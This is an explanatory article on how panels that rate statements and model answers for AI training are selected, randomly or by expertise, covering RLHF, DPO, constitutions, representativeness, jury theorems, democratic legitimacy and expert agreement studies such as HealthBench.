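# Random or expert selection of the panels that rate statements for training AI

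## Rating panels and how their ratings train a model

A rating panel is a group of people whose judgments an AI developer uses to decide how a language model should behave. These raters may judge general statements about conduct, such as "the AI should refuse to give medical advice", or compare a model's answers to the same request. Developers need these judgments because a model trained only to predict text tends to reproduce what its training text contained, including abuse and prejudice, and because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write rules for one. The raters therefore have some influence on the values the finished model displays. A developer can hire whoever is available, draw raters by lot from the public, or choose them for their expertise, and some designs combine these methods.

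Ratings affect a model in two ways. A training algorithm uses raters' choices between answers as preference data to adjust the model. Raters' votes on statements decide which statements go into a constitution, a written list of principles that an AI system then applies to particular cases. Either method can give a model a rule about medical advice.

### Preference data

The dominant method of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps: raters rank a model's outputs, the developer aggregates the rankings where several people judged the same output, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, and the reward model guides further training of the language model.

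Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she may take two common painkillers on the same day. The developer has the model write two answers. In one, it declines and refers her to a pharmacist. In the other, it explains which combinations are safe and at what doses. A rater reads the request and both answers, then marks the one that better meets a given criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Each time the rater picks a refusal, she pushes the model towards the rule "the AI should refuse to give medical advice", even though she never sees that sentence. Ganguli (2024), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a lighter example in a lecture, in which a user requests something slanderous about the pirate Jack Sparrow. The model declines in one answer and complies in the other, and a rater told to choose the less harmful answer picks the refusal.

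In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) record each such choice as (x, y⁺, y⁻, r), where x is the request, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected answer and r the rater. Public datasets seldom include detailed demographic information about r, so it is hard for outsiders to find out whose judgments a model was trained on. A rater who compares 500 pairs has ten times the weight of one who compares 50, unless the developer corrects for it, as Sana and colleagues do by first averaging within each rater.

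If ten people judge the painkiller answers and seven prefer the refusal, the developer can record a plain win for the refusal or keep the figure of 70%. The reward model, usually a neural network, then learns to give every answer a number, R, so that the numbers fit the recorded choices. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links the two as follows:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

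The reward model predicts that raters will choose equally often between two answers with the same score, and that they will choose an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. If raters mostly chose refusals when the request was medical, refusals will also score higher on medical requests that no rater saw. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

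This procedure assumes that there is one true reward function and that every rater's choices reflect it, with some noise. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that this assumption does not hold for people with different values. When nurses and anxious patients disagree about the painkiller answers, fitting a single reward model merges their views in a way that is hard to inspect. The result depends on how many of each group the developer happened to hire.

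Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same records but dispenses with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model to reduce a loss, which Sana and colleagues give for a single comparison as

loss = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) − c]).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x. The term c is a baseline from a fixed reference model, normally the model before this training, and the positive number β scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against that baseline. A rater who chose the refusal therefore makes a refusal relatively more likely, without an intermediate score. RLHF and DPO differ little on the question of who should sit on the panel, since both use whatever the raters supplied as their target.

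### Statements and constitutions

Raters who judge statements work at a more general level. They read a statement such as "the AI should refuse to give medical advice" and agree, disagree or pass. The developer counts the votes, keeps the statements that clear some threshold, merges duplicates and edits the wording so the list can serve as a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this with a sample of American adults. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier introduced training on a constitution, using principles they put together themselves, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way.

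Once the medical statement is in the constitution, language models do the remaining work without the raters. Conitzer and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, the model answers the painkiller question, perhaps with a list of doses. The system draws a principle from the constitution and asks the model to revise its answer to follow it, then repeats this with another principle. If the medical principle is drawn, the model will probably replace the list of doses with a refusal. The request and the final revision become a training example.

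In the second stage, a separate feedback model receives a request, a few of the principles and two answers labelled A and B. The probabilities it assigns to the two labels are used to train a reward model, just as human choices would be. The procedure is then ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the comparisons come from a model applying principles that people approved.

One advantage, according to Anthropic, is that a developer can publish the values behind a model in plain language. A set of many thousand paired answers is much harder to read. The disadvantage is that the raters never see the rule applied. Someone may sincerely agree that an AI should refuse to give medical advice but still prefer the answer with the doses when she sees the painkiller question. The same panel could therefore produce a cautious model by voting on statements and a more forthcoming one by comparing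 answers. A vote for the rule also does not settle how far it extends, e.g. whether it covers first aid; the feedback model determines that case by case.

The threshold also makes the panel's membership matter most for statements that divide the public, because a few members may determine whether such a statement passes. A statement that nearly everyone supports will pass whoever is on the panel.

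### Who does the rating

Most projects do not plan who is on the panel. Conitzer and colleagues list the usual sources of raters in earlier research: Mechanical Turk, which is Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks; the freelancing site Upwork; and data-labelling firms such as Scale AI and Lionbridge. Sana and colleagues call the typical result a convenience sample, a group that was easy for the researcher to reach and in which some parts of the population are overrepresented and others underrepresented. These raters may work carefully, but nothing in how they are recruited gives reason to think that they judge as the public would or know more than the public does. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often justify these design choices only in part or not at all.

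In expert selection, a laboratory chooses raters for their training, credentials or reputation rather than their availability. It might have physicians compare the painkiller answers, because a physician can tell whether the doses are right.

Random selection begins with a target population, the people whose views the ratings are supposed to represent. Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone the AI system affects, and they add that somebody may have to speak for those whose preferences are hard to elicit, such as small children and animals. Organisers cannot oblige anyone to serve, so they invite people at random, and those who accept form the pool. The organisers then draw the panel from the pool, usually by a lottery with quotas, which set a minimum and a maximum number of members for each group. This method, called sortition, is used for citizens' assemblies, and a selection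 algorithm can make the draw. Many projects skip the random invitations and draw from a pool of volunteers. In either case the pool is partly self-selected, and even a fair lottery within it leaves out the people who chose not to join.

Randomly selected citizens can rate statements without preparation, in a few minutes each, or they can form a mini-public, a group that learns about the subject and discusses it first. One form of mini-public, the deliberative poll, surveys a random sample before and after briefing and moderated discussion. Raters can also be chosen in ways that use neither lot nor credentials. Conitzer and colleagues mention elected representatives and schemes in which people delegate their say to someone they trust.

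### Two senses of "representative"

Claims that a panel is representative can mean two things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

Demographic representativeness means that the panel matches the target population on recorded traits. Sana and colleagues define it through quotas, which set a lower and an upper bound on the number of panel members in each category of each trait. They apply the bounds to one trait at a time, so a panel can contain the right shares of graduates and pensioners even if hardly any of its pensioners are graduates.

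A panel's ratings are representative if they match those the target population would give under the same conditions. Conitzer and colleagues describe this goal when they ask for a subset of people whose feedback would align a model approximately as everyone's feedback would. The conditions matter because raters who have spent a weekend questioning doctors and pharmacists may well disagree with people in a telephone survey who have not. The proper comparison is with what the population would think after the same weekend, which nobody can observe directly.

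A little algebra shows how the two senses come apart. Divide the population into groups, for instance graduates and non-graduates. Let p be a group's share of the population, m the average rating that the whole group would give to a statement, and v the average rating from the members of that group who sit on the panel. If quotas have given every group its correct share, the panel's average differs from the population's by

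the sum over all groups of p × (v − m).

Quotas correct the shares p but do not directly change v − m, the gap between the people who take part and similar people who do not. If graduates who volunteer to rate chatbots like them more than other graduates do, and the same is true of non-graduates, a panel with the right proportions of both groups will still be too favourable to medical advice from an AI. A panel with the wrong proportions can still give the right average if the trait that defines the groups is unrelated to the answer.

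For their experiment, Sana and colleagues selected a panel to match American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They drew it from an international dataset without restricting it by place of residence, so it included raters from several countries. Such a panel could meet every quota for the United States, within the allowed tolerance, and still include people who had never lived there. It is an open question whether these people's ratings resemble those of Americans, and meeting the quotas does not settle it.

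### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment in 2023, proposed an early plan to train language models on the deliberations of mini-publics. He published *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 9 March of that year. He writes that a mini-public with some claim to be representative costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a developer could perhaps convene one to write a constitution, but not to judge each of millions of training examples. He offers a cheaper approximation and says that people should keep taking part in important decisions.

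His plan has four steps. First, hired workers pick out chatbot conversations that depend on values, such as those in grey areas of the developer's content policy, and leave out mathematics and plain questions of fact. Second, other people deliberate on these questions, using AI assistants to gather information and talking with one another to look for a compromise, while the developer records the exchange and its outcome. Third, the developer trains a language model on the recordings. Finally, copies of the model simulate a deliberation on a question that no human panel has considered, and some voting or bargaining rule turns the result into an answer.

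Leike describes a mini-public as a small, randomly selected group, but for the training data he would hire people of diverse backgrounds without requiring a random sample. He expects them to differ from the population that the technology affects, so he would have each participant write one or two pages about what has shaped their opinions, such as their upbringing, political leanings, firm moral convictions and formative experiences. He prefers this to demographic data because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

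The model would also learn something different than it would from RLHF or a constitution, namely to imitate how each participant deliberates, given that participant's written background. For the medical statement, it would learn how a person with a certain history argues and what he or she concludes. The developer could then simulate a panel whose mix of backgrounds matches the population's, even if the hired group's did not. This would partly correct the panel's composition, but only if the model accurately imitates people it never observed. Leike considers agreement with the decisions of real mini-publics the measure closest to what matters, and the most expensive to obtain. He also concedes that the people who record the deliberations have far more influence on the outcome than everyone else.

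AI laboratories have since funded research on AI and democracy. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says the laboratories define the relationship between AI and democracy in terms of deliberation and sortition, and considers this too narrow as a complete model of democracy.

### An invented case: 400 volunteers for 100 seats

For example, a laboratory might want 200 statements, including the one about medical advice, rated on behalf of a country where 35% of adults are graduates. The target population is all adults in the country. The pool is the 400 people who volunteered through an open call, of whom 240 are graduates. The laboratory will select 100 people from this pool as its panel.

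The laboratory could accept the first 100 of the 400 volunteers, hold a lottery among all 400, hold a lottery with a quota for education, or reserve some of the seats for experts. It knows each volunteer's level of education, but not whether the volunteers would rate the statements as other adults with the same education would.

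## Deciding what the ratings are for

The laboratory with 400 volunteers has to decide what it wants the ratings for before it chooses how to select the panel. Its 200 statements may include one about a safe dose and another about when a chatbot should report a user to the police, and a panel that suits one may not suit the other. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, supply evidence about something the designers don't know, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. He finds all three roles in published research on RLHF.

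### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension model, raters try to answer as the designers would. The developer should choose people who can reproduce its judgments, and it may drop those who diverge too often. A suitable question is "Which answer best fits company policy?" Agreement between raters is a sign of quality, and so is agreement with gold-standard labels, which are answers the designers marked themselves. Because there is a single target, the developer can treat disagreement as noise and record only the majority's choice. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they are free to overrule her. OpenAI largely followed this model for InstructGPT, a major RLHF project of 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a chat room and used 75% agreement with themselves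 as a soft cut-off for applicants.

In the evidence model, a rater's judgment can give the designers a reason to change their minds, because the rater may know something the designers do not. For a question of fact, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, the developer should choose raters for their knowledge and may exclude people who lack it. It might ask them, "Given what you know, is this answer true?" When raters who worked separately agree, they are probably right, so agreement is again a reason to trust the ratings, and a majority verdict is usually enough.

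Raters can also supply evidence about what a community believes. Whether a word is offensive depends on how people take it, so raters don't need credentials to help answer the question. The developer can recruit a sample that resembles the community, or a few people who are unusually good at sensing its views. Members of a sample can report their own reactions, while the good observers have to judge other people's, answering a question such as "Would most people find this offensive?" Disagreement is part of the finding, so if 60% of the sample takes offence, the developer should keep that percentage instead of just recording the word as offensive. Coyne advises against using gold-standard labels or agreement between raters as a test of quality in such cases.

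In the authority model, the developer has a reason to follow the raters' decision because of who the raters are, even if it thinks they decided badly. Coyne compares such a panel to a small legislature. A single rater lacks this authority, but he suggests that a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative selection from the population and, probably, if the developer consents. When asked a question like "Should the system be able to produce this output?", the raters know what their answer will do. Low agreement among them is not a defect, because the panel is setting a standard rather than detecting an existing one. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, partly because people who lose on one statement may win on the next, but a minority that loses on every statement may have a claim to extra weight.

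Coyne gives jury learning, a method from 2022, as one example of the authority model. It models each rater in a dataset individually and lets the person running the system choose which people or groups make up the jury, and in what proportions. It fits Coyne's conditions badly because it doesn't require that person to draw the jury at random.

Some of these roles conflict. If a developer selects raters who agree with its designers, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate, the raters lose the independence their authority would depend on. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, unless the designers simply want to follow the facts or the community. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries: people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to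 find the truth and because the jurors were chosen by lottery.

Vague instructions mix the roles by accident. The InstructGPT raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify by whose standard. One rater could apply company policy and another her own values. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters in published studies so often disagree. He is more worried about developers who advertise an expert or public panel but keep most of the control themselves, because blame for a harmful answer then seems to pass to the panel.

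### Four statements

The table applies the scheme to four statements that a laboratory might want rated.

| Statement | Role of the raters | Who should rate | Is agreement a sign of quality? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These two painkillers are safe together at the stated doses." | Evidence about a fact | People with medical knowledge | Yes, if they judged separately | Majority verdict |
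| "Quoting a slur from a song lyric is offensive." | Evidence about a community's views | A sample of the community | No | Percentage who agree |
| "The AI should alert the police when a user seems to be planning violence." | Authority | A random, representative panel | No | Result under a voting rule fixed beforehand |
| "The AI should not comment on the company's share price." | Extension | Staff, or raters trained on the policy | Yes, including agreement with the designers | Majority verdict, which the designers may overrule |

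The entries for the painkillers and the slur follow Coyne's recommendations for similar cases. The police statement, which sets privacy against safety, is harder to classify. He would first ask whether a fact or a community convention settles the matter. If neither does and reasonable people still disagree, he rules out the evidence model but allows both extension and authority. He would leave matters of tone to the designers because a company has a reputation to protect and some claim to decide how its product talks. Extension also keeps the developer responsible if somebody is harmed. But a rule about calling the police affects many people who had no part in writing it, and he gives democratic legitimacy more weight in such decisions.

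Coyne recommends the authority model for deciding whether an AI should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer, although he accepts that there is a fact of the matter. This recommendation is open to doubt, because a panel with that authority could vote to have the AI withhold a plain truth.

Many statements also need more than one kind of rater. Rating "The AI should refuse to give medical advice" depends partly on how often models get doses wrong, which physicians can judge, and partly on how much risk adults should be free to take with a chatbot, on which physicians have no special standing. Coyne would split such judgments into parts and collect ratings for each part separately. Designs that divide questions between the public and experts still need a rule for weighing the parts against each other. He replies that any single reward score already contains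 such a weighting, and that developers can also ask whether the weighting itself calls for extension, evidence or authority.

### Who gives better answers?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare the arguments for an epistocratic approach, which leaves an AI's rules to experts, with those for a democratic approach, which leaves them to the people affected. The experts are mainly experts on what one ought to do, such as moral philosophers, rather than physicians or engineers. Both approaches are compatible with RLHF or a constitution, since either group could write the principles or decide what the comparisons should contain.

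Some of the arguments concern results. Supporters of public panels hold that people know their own interests better than any expert does, that experts have biases that disadvantage some groups, and that people who have a say are unlikely to disadvantage themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible but incomplete. Voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests, and supporters would still have to estimate how biased a well-chosen expert panel would be and show that the public does better.

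Another argument is that large groups find the truth more reliably than small ones. Its basis is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out together with its later repairs. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that an odd number n of people vote. Each is right with the same probability p, and one person's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

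the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right. If p is above one half, the total rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p at 55%, a majority of three is right about 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem also applies to experts. If eleven experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. It would take roughly 200 citizens at 55% to match them.

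The comparison depends heavily on how accurate the experts are. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 75% of the time, and the 101 citizens do better. The citizens' advantage depends just as heavily on their own accuracy. If each citizen is right 45% of the time, their majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more citizens lowers that figure.

A developer seldom knows p for either group and has to rely on proxies such as degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people without a university education might be at least as competent on a given question. Estlund grants that some people judge better than others, but he denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could fairly object to being ruled by them.

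Condorcet's result also requires voters' errors to be independent, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. People who never speak to each other may have read the same article or learned the same method. Suppose that on 60% of questions the available information is good, and each citizen is right 75% of the time. On the other 40%, everyone has seen the same misleading claim, and each is right 25% of the time. Each citizen is right 55% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second. It is therefore right about 60% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if errors were independent, and a panel of ten thousand would do no better. Experts can share errors too. Eleven physicians who trained on the same outdated guideline can all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation that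 they were right.

Finally, the jury theorem requires a question to have a correct answer. It applies to the painkiller statement. It can also apply to the slur if the community's convention existed before the vote, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a social fact of this kind can make an answer correct. To apply it to the police statement, someone would have to maintain that a correct balance between privacy and safety exists independently of the vote. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, since people usually propose asking the public because they are unsure whether such questions have a correct answer. The jury theorem is therefore a reason to prefer accurate and varied raters on matters of fact, but only a weak reason to put questions of value to a random panel.

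### Coercion and the missing justification

Other arguments for public panels do not depend on the public giving better answers. A developer cannot justify an AI's rules by showing that they are correct, because reasonable people disagree about what an AI ought to do and whether there is a single right answer. Defenders of the democratic approach therefore seek to justify the rules politically, arguing that they are acceptable because the people who live under them had a say.

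Steingrüber and Baum think the best version of this argument is about coercion. They imagine a shopping assistant whose rules forbid it to buy meat. If almost all shopping goes through that assistant, whoever wrote the rules is restricting what its users can do. If a user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, she is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. The argument is therefore weaker when people can choose among more differently trained systems, and a government or an industry could remove much of the problem by keeping several available, regardless of who writes their rules.

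Experts could also handle moral uncertainty with a decision rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. They assign each moral view a probability, score the options according to each view, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose an expert panel gives 70% to a view that puts privacy first and 30% to a view that puts safety first. Doing nothing scores 0 on both views, while alerting the police scores −2 on the privacy view and +10 on the safety view. Alerting the police then totals 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 10 = 1.6, so the panel would recommend it even though it finds the privacy view more probable. The total is meaningful only if both views' scores are on a common scale, and the rule will do little to make someone who rejects the panel's probabilities feel less imposed upon.

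The democratic approach also has difficulties. Before anyone votes, somebody must decide that votes count equally, or who may take part, and people can reasonably dispute those rules. The principles that everyone can accept may also be too minimal to regulate a model, and a developer that strengthens them is again imposing values on those who disagree. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgment with public input and adding safeguards against AI monopolies.

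Even if their objections can be answered, the argument supports giving a say to everyone affected. A random panel gives a say to only a hundred people, and the rest of the population has to accept that those hundred act on its behalf.

### Resemblance and accountability

The political scientist Henry Farrell denies that they do. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* he draws on Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which analyses what she calls descriptive representation, the idea that an assembly represents people by resembling them. Its advocates have long compared the assembly to a map, as Mirabeau did before the Estates of Provence in 1789. Pitkin objects that a map only gives information about a country. Nobody in the country has authorised it to act, and it is not accountable to anyone there.

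Farrell's example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in which a broadly representative group would deliberate about rules for AI, including how a model should present disputed views. The company said the results were not meant to bind it, at least for now. Farrell argues that the public had delegated nothing to such a group, which would probably have disbanded before outsiders could complain about its decisions. The questions were ones that AI companies find a nuisance, and did not include who decides on new releases or who gets the money. He suspects that the method appeals both to sincere engineers, who see a kind of sampling problem they know how to solve, and to more cynical people, who want to hand over awkward decisions without becoming more accountable. He admits that this is speculative.

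If Pitkin is right, a random panel supplies what Coyne would class as evidence about a community's views. That evidence can be well worth having, but it only allows a laboratory to say that it consulted a sample of the public, not that the public decided.

Defenders of sortition have replied to the same objection in debates about citizens' assemblies, and *Citizens' assemblies and accountability* (Vandamme, 2023) reports two of their replies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore treats accountability as a matter of good government rather than part of what makes a system democratic. She would first find the institutions that include people most equally and then work out how to make them accountable. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that responsiveness, meaning whether decisions follow what the public wants, matters more than accountability, and that randomly chosen citizens can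 be responsive without facing re-election.

Guerrero also thinks elections provide much less accountability than people suppose. On a podcast of the University of Virginia School of Law, he said that voters who know little about what their representatives are doing lash out blindly at the polls. In an interview for Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he added that elections fill the American Congress with a disproportionate number of millionaires, lawyers and businesspeople. Vandamme accepts much of this criticism but thinks the objection still stands. Politicians who want to be re-elected at least try not to be caught breaking widely shared ethical norms, and if accountability is already weak, there is reason to be careful about weakening it further.

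Another reply, from Mansbridge's introduction to a symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, is that the Athenians regarded their Council of 500 and their large courts, both filled by lot, as acting on behalf of the whole city. Daniela Cammack, a contributor to the symposium, agrees but points out that Athens also had an assembly that any citizen could attend. She argues that we can infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide only if everyone who wished to take part could have done so. A lottery doesn't support that inference, because by design it turns away some people who want to take part.

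These replies apply only partly to AI. Guerrero has in mind bodies with real power and time to learn. In the interview he proposed thirty legislatures of 300 citizens, each covering one subject for a three-year term; Greene (2026), reviewing Guerrero's book on the idea, *Lottocracy*, gives the number of legislatures as twenty. A panel that rates statements for a company has neither the power nor the time. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen observes in the same symposium that Landemore's cases, including those from France and Iceland, all had the backing of elected institutions and would probably have worked differently without it. Elected officials can give an assembly they convene some of their own authorisation, but a private laboratory has none to give. The laboratory can still agree to be bound by the panel's votes, as Coyne suggests. This would give the panel some authority over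 the laboratory, but would not by itself show that users have any reason to accept the result.

A laboratory could also address accountability. Vandamme describes a form of accountability that involves giving reasons in public, without any threat of removal. An assembly can publish reports and take questions from journalists, and he considers giving the wider public a right to demand the dissolution of powerful assemblies. However, members are easier to lobby when their votes are known, and many people would refuse to serve if they had to defend themselves in public. About 40% of Americans say they are afraid of speaking before an audience. Vandamme also points out that it is often the organisers who claim that an assembly is representative and make the main design choices, so they should have to answer for those claims and choices. These points suggest that a laboratory should keep the individual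 votes of a rating panel secret, publish the totals and explain each result it declines to follow.

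## Choosing experts and what their ratings show

A laboratory that wants a statement about painkiller doses rated will look for people with medical knowledge. No register lists everyone qualified to judge a chatbot, so the laboratory has to define expertise by something it can check, and any such definition leaves out some people who would judge well.

### How developers find experts

Credentials are the easiest thing to check. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic professional tasks, the organisers wanted people with at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion and management. The experts who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years' experience. *ProfBench* (2025) describes narrower rules. Consultants generally needed two years at one of seven named firms, such as McKinsey or Deloitte, or four years elsewhere, and physicists and chemists generally needed a doctorate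 from one of the world's top 100 universities. Of the 38 annotators it lists by country, 20 were in the United States and another 11 in Britain, Canada and Australia. Rules like these keep out people who can't do the work, but they also exclude some who can, such as a small-town pharmacist who has corrected other people's dosing errors for twenty years. They also favour people who trained in the same few places and may have learned the same mistakes.

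Some developers hire a data-labelling company to find experts. The vendors for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found and vetted 49 experts in 12 industries, with at least two qualified annotators per field. Two annotators can catch each other's mistakes, but their ratings give little idea of how much people in a profession disagree.

Experts can also be chosen for their reputation. Forum AI offers expert evaluation of models' answers on politics and breaking news. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* explains that the company chooses well-known former policymakers, journalists and academics, none of them anonymous. The company argues that people with a public name to protect are harder to pressure, and it cares more about whether they can state opposing arguments fairly than about an exact partisan balance. It has a commercial interest in this argument. A public name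 can also make a rater less independent, since a commentator with a loyal audience may hesitate to call an answer fair when that audience would hate it. The method misses people who know a subject well but have no public profile.

Experts can also recommend one another. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) recruited ordinary workers mainly through online platforms, but found its 52 AI experts, who ranged from doctoral students to professors and engineers in industry, by word of mouth. This reaches busy people who would ignore an advertisement. But people tend to recommend those they know, so the panel is drawn largely from the circles of whoever was asked first, and nobody can calculate an outsider's chance of being invited. Choosing at random from a long list of nominated experts would reduce this problem.

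Screening tests assess what candidates can do rather than their past experience. *GDPval* added a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz to its requirements. A quiz works well when its questions have known answers, but otherwise it tends to select people who agree with whoever wrote it. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) began with six mental health experts, chosen by application and interview. After a pilot, the researchers kept three, partly for following the annotation guide, and then narrowed the group to two who consistently approved each other's annotations. This is a sensible way to get consistent training data, but the agreement between those two doesn't show what the other four thought, and a developer who quoted it as agreement among experts would be misleading people.

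### The HealthBench physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how models handle medical conversations. Its expert panel is one of the largest that any developer has described. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 scenarios, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

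Doctors also checked the grading. Each read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 of the doctors. Two doctors usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's own evaluation reported lower agreement between doctors, 55% to 75%, presumably because it calculated agreement differently.

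The doctors agreed 77.5% of the time, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). A simple percentage doesn't separate this chance agreement from the rest.

Borgohain and Mariathas then analyzed the sources of variation in the judgments. Only 2.4% of it reflected which doctor was judging, so few doctors were consistently strict or lenient. Another 15.8% reflected which criterion they were applying. The remaining 81.8% was specific to particular cases. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the subject of the conversation explained almost none of it. Some of it may be chance, because a doctor might judge the same case differently a second time, but nobody tested this.

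Doctors had separately labelled some chatbot conversations as lacking information or being ambiguously phrased, and others as involving real medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing, 13.4% of cases with only real medical uncertainty, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They could apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled, but had more trouble when they didn't know enough about the patient. These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling in the missing details would reduce disagreement somewhat but leave most of it in place.

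Much of what medical raters judge can also be checked against clinical guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper that faults medical AI for neglecting treatment outcomes, compares guidelines with the 1,135 criteria of a related test, HealthBench Professional. It sets aside 150 criteria about matters such as formatting and finds guideline support for 881 of the remaining 985. Another 28 contradicted guidelines, and nine concerned matters on which guidelines note a lack of consensus or evidence. A language model did most of the matching, and the paper lowers its estimate of the share with support from 89% to 86% to allow for errors. On questions like these, doctors' ratings are evidence about facts, and a developer who doubts a rating can check the guidelines.

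### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Answers about mental health are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company drew on more than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300, and that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. The company had also written guides to the behaviour it wanted, which outside experts reviewed, so these figures may partly reflect how consistently clinicians applied the guides.

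Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied a much smaller panel in much more detail. They invented messages from users whose symptoms varied in severity and in how openly they were expressed, then collected 90 answers from each of four models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them, scoring eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). This produced 1,080 annotations, or 8,640 ratings.

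The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest)].

V(answers) is the variance due to some answers being better than others. V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, such as one rater's unusual reaction to one answer. If the psychiatrists had always agreed on each answer's score, the ICC would be 1. If the scores depended only on who was rating and on chance, it would be about 0. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

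Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings and dealt them out to the answers at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before relying on the data. It is negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. For example, if one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, their ratings of the same answer always differ by two points. But two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings match about half the time, because both may come from the same rater, so alpha is close to −1.

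| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
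| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

No factor came near either threshold. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor, while Psychiatrist A spread ratings over 3, 4 and 5. This pattern is close to the imaginary case above and explains why alpha is negative.

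These statistics can overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. The ICC also falls when the answers are very similar, because there is little real difference between them to detect. On severity of harm, for example, all three psychiatrists gave average scores of 3.9 or more, so few answers can have seemed dangerous to them. Across all factors, a typical rating was about half a point from the average of the three.

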